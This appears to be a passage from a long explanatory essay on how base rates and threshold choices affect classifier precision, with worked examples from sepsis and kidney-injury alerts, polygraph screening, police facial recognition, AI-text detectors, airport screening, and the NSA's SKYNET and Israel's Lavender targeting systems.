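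Clinicians usually accept missing a clot in about 1% to 2% of the patients they rule out, similar to the miss rate after a normal CT scan. By that standard, the checklist is safe for the first group but not for the second.

### Sepsis and kidney-injury alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, released a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several outside validations, including one led by Andrew Wong in 2021, found that the model had poor discrimination and calibration. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its area under the ROC curve in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

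Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The study set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The base rates below leave out cases that began before the model could give a reliable score.

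| Health system | Base rate | Threshold (0–100) | False-positive rate | Precision | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version was better than the old one everywhere. At the same sensitivity, the old version's precision was only 7% to 14%. But a threshold from one hospital would be badly wrong at another. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan, where the threshold would have to be as low as 14 to catch 60%.

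Adjusting for the base rate wouldn't solve this. Sepsis is more than twice as common in Michigan as at MetroHealth, so if the model had the same error rates at both, its precision in Michigan would be nearly 40%, three times the real figure. The two hospitals with the highest base rates, Michigan and Oregon, are specialist centres with more complicated patients, and more of their cases begin after admission, when sepsis is harder to predict. Because of local tuning, the four hospitals were also running slightly different models.

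The 60% sensitivity is also a favorable estimate. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the study excluded them. Counting them as misses would reduce sensitivity to about 42%.

Even two hospitals with nearly the same base rate can get very different results from the same model and threshold. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) set thresholds at one South Korean hospital, where 11.4% of admissions involved a kidney injury, and applied them unchanged at another, where 10.7% did. The model that ranked patients best at the first hospital had a precision of 61% there. If its error rates had stayed the same, its precision at the second hospital would have been 59%. It was 24%, because the false-positive rate rose from 7% to 27.5% and sensitivity fell from 87% to 73%. For a set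 of intensive-care patients with a base rate of 4.9%, the same calculation gives a precision of 38%, much closer to the measured 33%. As with Google's mammography system in London, the main change at the second hospital was in something other than the base rate.

### Wrong threshold or weak classifier

When a model fails at a new hospital, the operator needs to know whether moving the threshold would help. To find out, Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, trained nine deep-learning models to detect abnormal heart sounds in children and applied them to two other collections of recordings, one 20.5% abnormal and the other 80%. They compared three thresholds: the default of 0.5, the one with the best Youden's index on the training collection, and the one with the best index on the new collection, which requires labels for that collection.

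On the collection with 20.5% abnormal recordings, even the ideal threshold raised balanced accuracy by only 0.022 on average. The best model reached 0.68, while guessing would score 0.5. Changing the threshold couldn't make these models accurate, because they didn't separate normal from abnormal recordings well enough.

On the collection where 80% of recordings were abnormal, one model caught 0.4% of the abnormal recordings at the default cut-off. At the ideal cut-off, it caught 82%, with a specificity of 98.5%. The model still ranked the recordings well, much as EchoNext-Mini ranked patients usefully even though its probabilities were far too high. The cut-off from the training collection didn't help at all. Only one of the nine models reached a sensitivity and specificity of at least 70% with a cut-off chosen without labels from the new collection.

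The scores within each class must have changed, because the jump in base rate alone would not have moved the threshold with the best Youden's index. The collections also differed in patients' ages, recording methods, diseases and sound quality, so the experiment can't show which of these was responsible. Comparing thresholds is still useful to any hospital with a few hundred labelled local cases, because if even the best possible threshold performs badly, the hospital needs a different model.

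### Alert fatigue

The cost rule gives every false alarm the same weight. In a hospital, each false alarm does more harm as the number of alarms rises, because staff who see too many stop responding to the correct ones. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) cites research in which clinicians overrode between roughly half and 96% of medication safety alerts. Many overrides are right. If one alert in ten is correct, staff should override the other nine, and the harm comes from overriding the correct one too.

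Among 10,000 patients at a base rate of 1%, the bell-curve classifier catches 57 of the 100 positives with a threshold of 1.83 and 84 with a threshold of 1. Lowering the threshold also raises the number of alarms from about 390 to 1,650. If the extra alarms led staff to ignore a third of all alarms, the lower threshold would help no more patients than the higher one.

The weight given to each false alarm can also include fatigue. Suppose that, starting from the higher threshold, every 100 extra false alarms make staff 5 percentage points less likely to respond to any alarm. They would then overlook about 2.9 of the 57 positives that the classifier had caught, which would do as much harm as 54 false alarms. Each extra false alarm would therefore count as about 1.5 units of harm instead of 1, assuming that ignoring an alarm saves no time. The 5-point figure is invented, and a hospital would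 have to measure its own by tracking how often staff respond to correct alarms as the total number of alarms changes.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse because it lowers the base rate for each prediction. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to check four to eight high scores for each real case over a whole hospital stay, or 21 to 35 if the model is predicting whether sepsis will begin within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. Boulanger cites evidence that doctors comply more often when alerts are graded by severity and only the most serious ones interrupt them.

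### Ruling in and ruling out

Many clinical tools use two thresholds instead of using one to decide both who needs treatment and who can safely go home. Patients below the lower threshold need no further tests, those above the upper one start treatment, and those in between have a second test. In the table, the bell-curve classifier rules patients out if their chance of disease is below 1% and rules them in if it is 50% or more.

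| Base rate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Ruled out | Second test | Ruled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 3.30 | 83.5% | 16.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | −0.20 | 2.10 | 38.0% | 55.7% | 6.2% |

Both thresholds fall when disease becomes more common, and the group that needs a second test more than triples. An epidemic therefore raises demand for second tests even if the same number of people arrive. If the hospital can't meet that demand, it has to accept more risk in one of the other groups.

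Fixed accuracy standards are hard to apply across a range of base rates. *Genetic testing for indeterminate thyroid cytology* covers tests for thyroid lumps that a biopsy can't classify. It gives the accepted minimums as a negative predictive value of 94% for ruling cancer out and a precision of 60% for ruling it in. Where 20% to 40% of lumps are cancerous, it recommends a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. By Bayes' rule, a test with exactly that sensitivity and specificity has a precision of 53% when 20% of lumps are cancerous and a negative predictive value of 92% when 40% are. It meets both minimums only when prevalence is between 25% and about 34%.

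A high negative predictive value can also simply reflect that the condition is rare. Namaganda, Gennatas and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda*, built a model to find patients whose HIV treatment wasn't controlling the virus, who made up 6.4% of the total. One of its thresholds flags the 5% of patients at highest risk, to match what clinics can handle. At that threshold, precision was 34%, about five times the base rate. The negative predictive value was 94.9%, but flagging nobody would give 93.6%, and the model found only about a quarter of the affected patients. Clinics could reasonably use this threshold to choose whom to see first, but not to tell the other patients that they are safe.

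Doctors can also adjust the threshold to each patient's risk. When they suspect a lung clot, they often measure D-dimer, a substance that blood clots release as they break down, and some methods set a higher D-dimer limit for patients whose symptoms make a clot less likely. Geersing and colleagues found that in primary care, one such method ruled out a clot in 62% of patients and missed clots in fewer than 0.7% of them. Among referred patients, it missed clots in 3.1%. Adjusting the limit for age instead missed clots in 0.7% to 0.8% of referred patients but ruled out a clot in only about a third.

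A second test also has a spectrum problem, because the healthy people who reach it are the ones who looked ill on the first. At a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 1, about 5% of the bell-curve classifier's flags are correct. A follow-up test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would raise this to 33% among patients it also flags, if its errors were independent of the classifier's. If it instead wrongly flags 30% of the healthy people it receives, rather than 10%, precision reaches only 14%. Hospitals should therefore measure the second test's specificity on patients whom the first test has already flagged.

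## Screening large populations for rare offences or threats

Mass screening examines people whom nobody suspects, whereas hospital patients usually come in because something is wrong. Nearly everyone screened is therefore innocent, and the base rate may be one in a thousand or much lower. Someone usually checks each alarm before the organisation acts on it, and that person's error rates also depend on the base rate.

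### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

US security agencies use polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily reactions during questioning, to look for spies among their staff. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee calculated how well a polygraph with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 would perform on 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The committee thought real polygraphs were less accurate than this. It compared a "suspicious" threshold, which catches most spies, with a "friendly" one, which flags few employees.

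| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

The friendly threshold's high accuracy is weak evidence that it works, because failing nobody would be 99.9% accurate. Passing at this threshold also barely lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 before the test to about 1 in 1,245 after it. Yet the committee found a widespread belief among security officials that passing "cleared" an employee.

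Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, the same two thresholds would have precisions of 83% and 98%. Someone who has seen polygraphs work well in criminal investigations could therefore badly overrate them for screening. A more accurate test would only partly offset the low base rate. According to the National Academies, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the number of false alarms per spy by about two thirds when the test catches half of all spies. Lowering the base rate from one in two to one in 1,000 multiplies that number by about 1,000.

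Moving from the friendly threshold to the suspicious one catches six more spies but fails 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. The suspicious threshold is therefore better if missing a spy is more than about 260 times as bad as failing a loyal employee. If it is less than about 20 times as bad, failing nobody is better than using either threshold.

A ratio of 260 may be reasonable if failing the test leads only to a discreet check of someone's records, but it is much harder to defend if failing damages a career. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years. The National Research Council committee declined to put such harms on a single scale. It concluded that polygraphs are too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that a failed test should at most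 trigger a detailed investigation.

Real screening would probably do worse than the table suggests, because the questions change along with the base rate when examiners test employees instead of suspects. All 57 studies that the committee used to measure accuracy involved specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. A screening examiner has no incident to ask about and must ask vague questions about a whole career, which even loyal people may find hard to answer.

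### False alerts per face and per alert

Live facial recognition software compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and alerts officers if the similarity score for a comparison reaches a threshold. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), official guidance for British police, defines the false alert rate as false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the camera. Almost nobody who passes is on the list, so this is nearly the same as the false-positive rate, and it doesn't measure what share of the alerts are wrong.

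The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of a five-month trial that ended in October 2026. The system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. The police reported an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of all scanned faces that led to a wrong alert. The share of alerts that were wrong was 3.1%. Both figures are correct, but an officer deciding how much to trust an alert needs the second.

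London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes a log of its live facial recognition deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Its entries up to 16 October total about 4.65 million faces and 2,880 alerts, 17 of which officers confirmed as false. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* and Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) give figures for two smaller operations.

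| Police force | Faces | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong per million faces | Share of alerts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 3.7 | 0.6% |
| Western Australia | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 6.5 | 3.1% |
| Essex | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 100% |

The British Transport Police made slightly fewer errors per face than the Met, but their only alert was wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September they had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests from the technology. Either very few people on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed them, and the alerts alone aren't enough to tell which.

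Location mainly affects the number of correct alerts. On 17 July the Met scanned 28,555 faces in Brixton and got 25 alerts. On 6 August it scanned 28,189 near Leicester Square, with almost the same watchlist, and got one. All 26 alerts were correct. At the Met's average false-alert rate, each deployment should produce about 0.1 false alerts. At these rates of correct alerts, about 0.4% of alerts would be false in Brixton and about 9% near Leicester Square.

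A longer watchlist produces more correct alerts and more false ones. More of the passers-by are on the list, but each is also compared with more faces, so a chance resemblance is more likely. If the added people are as likely to walk past as those already listed, the false alert rate rises but the share of alerts that are wrong stays about the same. If they are less likely to walk past, for example because they live far away, that share rises too. The Met's watchlists hold about 18,000 people, while all of Essex's together held 1,322. The Met has a higher false alert rate, but a smaller share of its alerts are wrong because it gets about four times as many correct alerts per face scanned. The comparison is rough, because the forces use different software and Essex had only one false alert.

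The College of Policing suggests a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most situations. At a rate of 0.1%, the Met's 4.65 million faces would produce 4,650 false alerts. If the number of correct alerts stayed the same, 62% of all alerts would be wrong. The official limit is far too loose to ensure that most alerts are right, and the good results come from systems with false alert rates hundreds of times lower.

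The Met's log doesn't include sensitivity. The guidance describes how to measure it by putting police staff on a test watchlist, having them walk past the cameras and counting how often the system recognises them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how many wanted people a stricter threshold would miss. The police also decide for themselves which alerts were correct. The log has about 50 alerts that the Met counts as true but did not confirm, and if all were wrong, the share of wrong alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%.

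### The dispute over the police threshold

The Met used a threshold of 0.64 throughout 2026. The police's case for a high threshold rests largely on *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a test by the UK's National Physical Laboratory. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, the test found that at 0.6 or above, the system had very few false positives and no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex. The police also say that officers assess every alert before acting. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and that they led to 962 arrests.

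Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, replied that the test had confirmed race and sex biases and that the police were relying on a setting to contain them. Later figures give this objection some support. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's 2025 report involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval around eight in ten runs from 44% to 97%, so equal false alert rates are plausible only if at least about 44% of the people scanned were Black. The watchlist, as well as the algorithm, may contribute to the imbalance. If Black people are overrepresented on it, a Black passer-by is compared with more faces that resemble theirs.

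Critics also disagree with the police about what counts as an error. In Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposes waiting to see how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted. Convictions are a poor measure of the software, because an acquittal wouldn't show that the camera identified the wrong person. But the proposal does point to a gap in the police figures, which count an alert as "correct" if the person is on the list, whether or not they have done anything that justifies stopping them. Fewer than half of the alerts in Western Australia led to an arrest.

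The strongest objection is to the scan itself, which critics regard as a search without suspicion, and it would apply even if there were no false alerts. The cost rule treated correctly passing an innocent person as harmless. Western Australia scanned about 11,300 faces for each arrest. If each scan does even a small harm, raising the threshold can't reduce the total harm from scanning, because the cameras scan everyone whatever the threshold. That harm affects whether and where to deploy the system, but not how to set the threshold.

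### AI-text detectors

Schools and publishers use detectors to find text written by AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. Their 1,992 passages covered six genres, including news, reviews and résumés, and paired human writing with text from four AI models. On medium and long passages, Pangram wrongly flagged almost no human writing and missed almost no AI writing. Its errors rose slightly on short passages, and it still worked on text that the tool StealthGPT had rewritten to sound human. GPTZero and OriginalityAI were unreliable on passages under 50 words and vulnerable to such rewriting. Jabarian and Imas judged the open-source detector unsuitable for high-stakes use.

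One study of AI-text detectors first sets each detector's threshold to maximise Youden's index. If 5% of texts are machine-written, this treats a missed AI text as 19 times as bad as a false accusation, which few teachers would accept. The study therefore also proposes a policy cap, which is the highest false-positive rate an institution will tolerate. The institution then adjusts the threshold to stay below that cap. Of the detectors tested, only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% and still detect AI text well.

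The table shows what such a cap achieves, assuming that a detector catches 90% of machine-written texts.

| False-positive rate | Precision if 5% are machine-written | Honest writers flagged per 10,000 texts | Precision if 50% are machine-written | Honest writers flagged per 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 48 | 99% | 25 |
| 1% | 83% | 95 | 99% | 50 |
| 5% | 49% | 475 | 95% | 250 |

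At a false-positive rate of 5%, a flag is correct only about half the time in a class where few students cheat, but it is fairly strong evidence where half do. Even at the 0.5% cap, a student who submits 40 honest essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. If the detector instead reacts to a particular writing style, most students will never be falsely flagged, but a few will be flagged repeatedly.

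The test was also small for such a strict cap. A single genre had about a sixth of the passages, so even if it produced no false positives, the true false-positive rate for that genre could be as high as 0.9% by the rule of three, nearly twice the cap.

Evidence from 2026 shows that the problem has reached publishing, but not how common it is. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that editors are using imperfect detectors to reject machine-written submissions, and that some writers say they were falsely accused. Such complaints aren't enough to calculate a false-positive rate, because some writers who did use AI also deny it, and nobody has counted the honest submissions that passed. The four AI models in Jabarian and Imas's test are also out of date, so the detectors may now miss more or less AI text than they did then.

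### The checker's threshold moves too

Human review is the usual safeguard against false alarms, but people are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

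Much of the rise in misses comes from a change of threshold. If a searcher's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one with a target present and one without, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to raising the threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations. If the curves are two standard deviations apart, the threshold that minimises total errors would rise by 2.3 standard deviations. The volunteers therefore behaved like a classifier that partly corrects for the base rate and treats both errors as equally bad. That is sensible for a laboratory task but dangerous when a miss lets a gun onto an aeroplane.

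People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking shows that they often stop before they have looked at the target. Some misses are slips from pressing the same key repeatedly, and letting people correct their answers removes many of these in easy tasks but not in hard ones. Telling searchers how likely the next image is to contain a target does not remove the effect of rarity.

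Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found this in newly trained US airport screeners searching for threats. In a breast-screening clinic, researchers added images of known cancers to the normal workload. Readers missed these cancers more than twice as often as when they read the same images in a set with many cancers.

The software's threshold changes the reviewer's error rate. Suppose a luggage scanner flags 80% of weapons, but only 1% of its flags are right. If the reviewer then misses 30% of the flagged weapons, the two together catch 56% of all weapons. A stricter threshold might flag only 65% of weapons, with half of the flags right. If the reviewer then misses only 7% of the flagged weapons, the total caught rises to 60%, even though the scanner flags fewer weapons.

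Police officers checking facial recognition alerts face the opposite situation. More than 99% of the Met's alerts are right, so officers have good reason to expect a match and may need a lot of evidence to reject one. South West Londoner reports that the system mistook Shaun Thompson for someone on its watchlist, and that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but false alerts can do harm even when they are rare.

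Airports try to keep screeners alert by inserting fake threats into images of real bags. The fakes make targets more common, and they allow airports to measure how many threats each screener misses, which real threats are far too rare to reveal. Measurement is the easier use, since 200 inserted images are enough to estimate a 30% miss rate with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Raising the prevalence to 50%, where the volunteers did best, would require a fake threat in half of all bags, and staff would have to view each of those bags again in case the fake had hidden a real threat. Inserting fakes into 2% of bags leaves screeners in the range where people miss a lot.

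A short burst of training may require fewer resources. In laboratory studies, a session with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback was poor. The researchers also tried this with the airport screeners, but with their design they couldn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra targets.

### Why a second test must be independent

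As with follow-up tests in hospitals, a second test can make up for a weak first one only if it makes different mistakes. The table compares three hypothetical follow-ups, each given to the 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees who fail the polygraph at the suspicious threshold.

| Follow-up | Spies who fail both | Loyal employees who fail both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation that catches 90% of spies and wrongly accuses 1% of others | 7.2 | 16 | 31% |
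| Second polygraph, if its errors were independent | 6.4 | 256 | 2.4% |
| Second polygraph that 95% of these spies and 80% of these loyal employees fail again | 7.6 | 1,278 | 0.6% |

The last row is probably closest to what would happen if an agency repeated the polygraph. The test responds to fear and anxiety as well as lying, so a loyal employee who was nervous the first time is likely to be nervous again. The National Research Council committee cites evidence that truthful people react more strongly when others believe they are guilty, so failing once could make a second failure more likely.

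Repeating the test doesn't help much with missed spies either. At the friendly threshold, a spy has a 20% chance of failing. Three independent tests would raise the chance of failing at least one to 49% and triple the number of false alarms, but someone who stays calm the first time will probably stay calm again. The committee thought that even if Robert Hanssen, a spy within the FBI, had taken three polygraphs during 15 years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before any of them detected him.

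Doctors can often follow a screening test with a more accurate one, such as a biopsy after a mammogram. The committee found no equivalent follow-up test for the polygraph. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine polygraphs with other evidence, such as background checks, but found no serious research on how well this works.

The same reasoning applies to face recognition and AI-text detection. An officer who compares a passer-by with the watchlist photograph is partly repeating the software's test, because someone who looks enough like the photograph to fool the software may fool the officer too. Checking an identity document is much closer to an independent test. A second AI-text detector may flag the same formulaic prose as the first, so a teacher would learn more from earlier drafts or from asking the student to explain the essay.

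## Military targeting without reliable labels

An armed force that uses a classifier to look for enemy fighters often can't check an alert the way a police officer can check a facial recognition alert, by asking to see an identity document. The force doesn't know how many fighters there are, it has confirmed labels for only a few of them, and if it attacks the wrong person it may never find out.

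### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like al-Qaeda's couriers. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, is the main evidence about the program. The analysts had phones belonging to just seven known couriers. They used 80 measurements to describe each phone's travel and calling patterns, and wanted to score about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan.

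To test the model, the analysts left out one courier at a time, trained it to tell the other couriers' phones from ordinary phones, and compared the left-out courier's score with those of 100,000 phones drawn at random. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the model flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then added phones from intelligence reports about couriers to the training data, and the rate fell to 0.008%.

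Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones means about 99,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.008% means 4,400. The slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were, so the table uses three assumed numbers.

| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers flagged | Precision with 99,000 false alarms | Precision with 4,400 false alarms |
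|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 250 | 0.25% | 5.4% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2.5% | 36% |

Even with the lower rate, most flags would be wrong unless Pakistan had about 8,800 couriers.

Seven positives are also far too few to measure sensitivity. If the model found four of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 90%. The analysts also reported the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each courier's rank. The final model scored 1/14, which it would get by ranking one courier second and the other six far down the list. The earlier model scored slightly better on this measure, even though it had 22 times as many false alarms.

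The reported false-alarm rate may be too low. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, quoted in Popular Science, considers the evaluation worthless if the analysts trained and tested the model on the same records. They held each courier out of training for testing, so his objection doesn't apply to the miss rate. But the slides give no sign that they held out the ordinary phones. The model was a random forest, a kind of decision-tree ensemble, and testing it on phones it had trained on would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

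The analysts also treated every random phone as a non-target, which biases the estimate in the other direction. If there were 5,000 couriers, about nine of the 100,000 random phones would belong to couriers, and the model would flag four or five of them. The 0.008% figure comes from only eight flagged phones, so about half of the "false alarms" would be real couriers. If there were only 50 couriers, the assumption would hardly matter.

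The results also depended on the comparison group. A simpler early model had an equal error rate (the error rate when misses and false alarms are equally frequent) of 10% to 20%. It did much worse when the comparison group consisted of phones that analysts had seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, which is the population SKYNET was meant to search.

### A lead or a target

When the analysts ran the final model on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 with the highest scores were already under surveillance, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. They took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The result shows that the model was far better than chance at finding people who already interested the NSA, but not that those people were couriers, and the other 479 phones remained unlabelled.

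SKYNET gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviewing Osama bin Laden. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda. According to The Intercept (2015), Zaidan "absolutely" denied this, and he appears to have been on a US watchlist before SKYNET flagged him. An evaluation that treated earlier suspicion as proof of membership would count him as a correct detection. His travel and contacts may well have resembled a courier's, as would those of any reporter doing the same job.

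The slides don't support the claim in some coverage that SKYNET was a machine for choosing whom to kill. They describe the results as preliminary, and a courier is often more useful alive, as when the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one. A second set of slides, in The Intercept's *SKYNET*, lists courier models among many other signals, including repeated visits to certain places and frequent SIM card changes. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) summarises the process as automated analysis followed by "analytic triage".

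The choice of threshold depends heavily on this distinction. If there were 500 couriers and the lower false-alarm rate were correct, the list would contain about 18 innocent people for each courier. It would usefully narrow the search for an analyst starting with 55 million phones, although it would still put thousands of innocent people under suspicion. Using the same list to decide whom to bomb would be indefensible.

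How the NSA used the output remains unknown, and the agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about it. Other leaked documents show that phone metadata helped to identify drone targets, and the former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Neither fact establishes that a SKYNET score led to a strike. The two sets of slides don't document such a link, but they don't rule it out.

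### The dispute over Lavender

The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli military system, is more directly about actual strikes but more disputed. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with its sister publication Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They also said that at its peak it marked 37,000 of the 2.3 million residents as potential targets, most of them alleged junior militants.

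The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they deny using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer account (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, they say that an analyst must examine each proposed target independently, that an authorised officer must approve it, and that a person's presence in the database can't be the sole basis for an attack.

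The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. He described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists" and, in lecture footage obtained by +972 Magazine, said that his staff ranked the results and determined the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. If the tool was a separate system, the IDF's description of Lavender could still be correct.

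The IDF and the officers may disagree about human review partly because the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what happened in practice. The officers' accounts also aren't fully consistent with each other. Several said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, while one said mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't establish the facts without access to the systems.

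### What the 10% error rate measured

According to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it was correct in 90% of cases, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

The 90% is a precision, so if it held for all 37,000 people, there would be 3,700 mistakes, or between about 2,600 and 5,100 if the sample contained 300 people. The 3,700 would be about 0.16% of everyone in Gaza who wasn't a militant, which is lower than the first SKYNET rate. The check couldn't measure sensitivity, because nobody sampled the people Lavender hadn't flagged.

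Staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. If one in ten of the people they confirmed as affiliated had such a civilian job, precision for fighters would have been 81%. One source said the training data labelled civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives", which would teach the model to look for civilian patterns of communication.

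The published accounts don't explain what evidence staff used to confirm each person. If they relied on the same phone records as the model, they could easily have repeated its mistakes. A check of names would also miss cases where a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, which one officer said accounted for most of the mistakes. If the name was right 90% of the time, the phone was with that person 90% of the time, and the two errors were independent, strikes would have the right target only 81% of the time.

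Human Rights Watch describes the tool in the presentation as using positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model learns from known positives and a large group whose status is unknown. Suppose an army has identified a random quarter of all militants. For any set of features, the chance of being an identified militant is then a quarter of the chance of being a militant, so multiplying the first by four would give the second. But the army can't know that the fraction is a quarter without knowing the base rate.

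It also needs the known militants to be typical of the rest, and here they probably weren't. An officer told +972 Magazine that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. A model trained mainly on senior operatives would have learned how they used their phones, and the army then applied it to junior ones. Without a representative sample of junior militants, no one can soundly measure how many of them the model misses, or correct its scores for their true number.

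### Lowering the threshold to find more targets

One senior officer said that on a day without targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors kept demanding more. Another said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to "Where's Daddy?", a tracking system that alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

Under the cost rule, there are no attacks on days when nobody scores above the cut-off. A quota instead requires lowering the cut-off until enough people score above it. The table shows how a quota affects the bell-curve classifier in a hypothetical population of a million people, 2% of whom are militants.

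| Threshold | People flagged | Precision of the whole list | Precision among people added by the last reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.74 | 909 | 90% | – |
| 3.0 | 4,496 | 71% | 66% |
| 2.5 | 12,256 | 50% | 39% |
| 2.0 | 32,295 | 31% | 19% |

A check at the first threshold would correctly find an error rate of 10%, but at the last threshold 69% of the people on the list would be there wrongly. The third column understates the problem if the army has already attacked the people at the top of the list, because new targets then come from the last group added, where four in five are civilians.

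Lowering the threshold also changes the implied judgment about which error is worse. At 3.74, the least suspicious person on the list has an 83% chance of being a militant, so using that threshold implies that killing a civilian is about five times as bad as sparing a militant. At 2.0, that person's chance is 13%, which implies that sparing a militant is nearly seven times as bad as killing a civilian. An officer who lowers the threshold to fill a list changes this judgment without anyone having to justify it.

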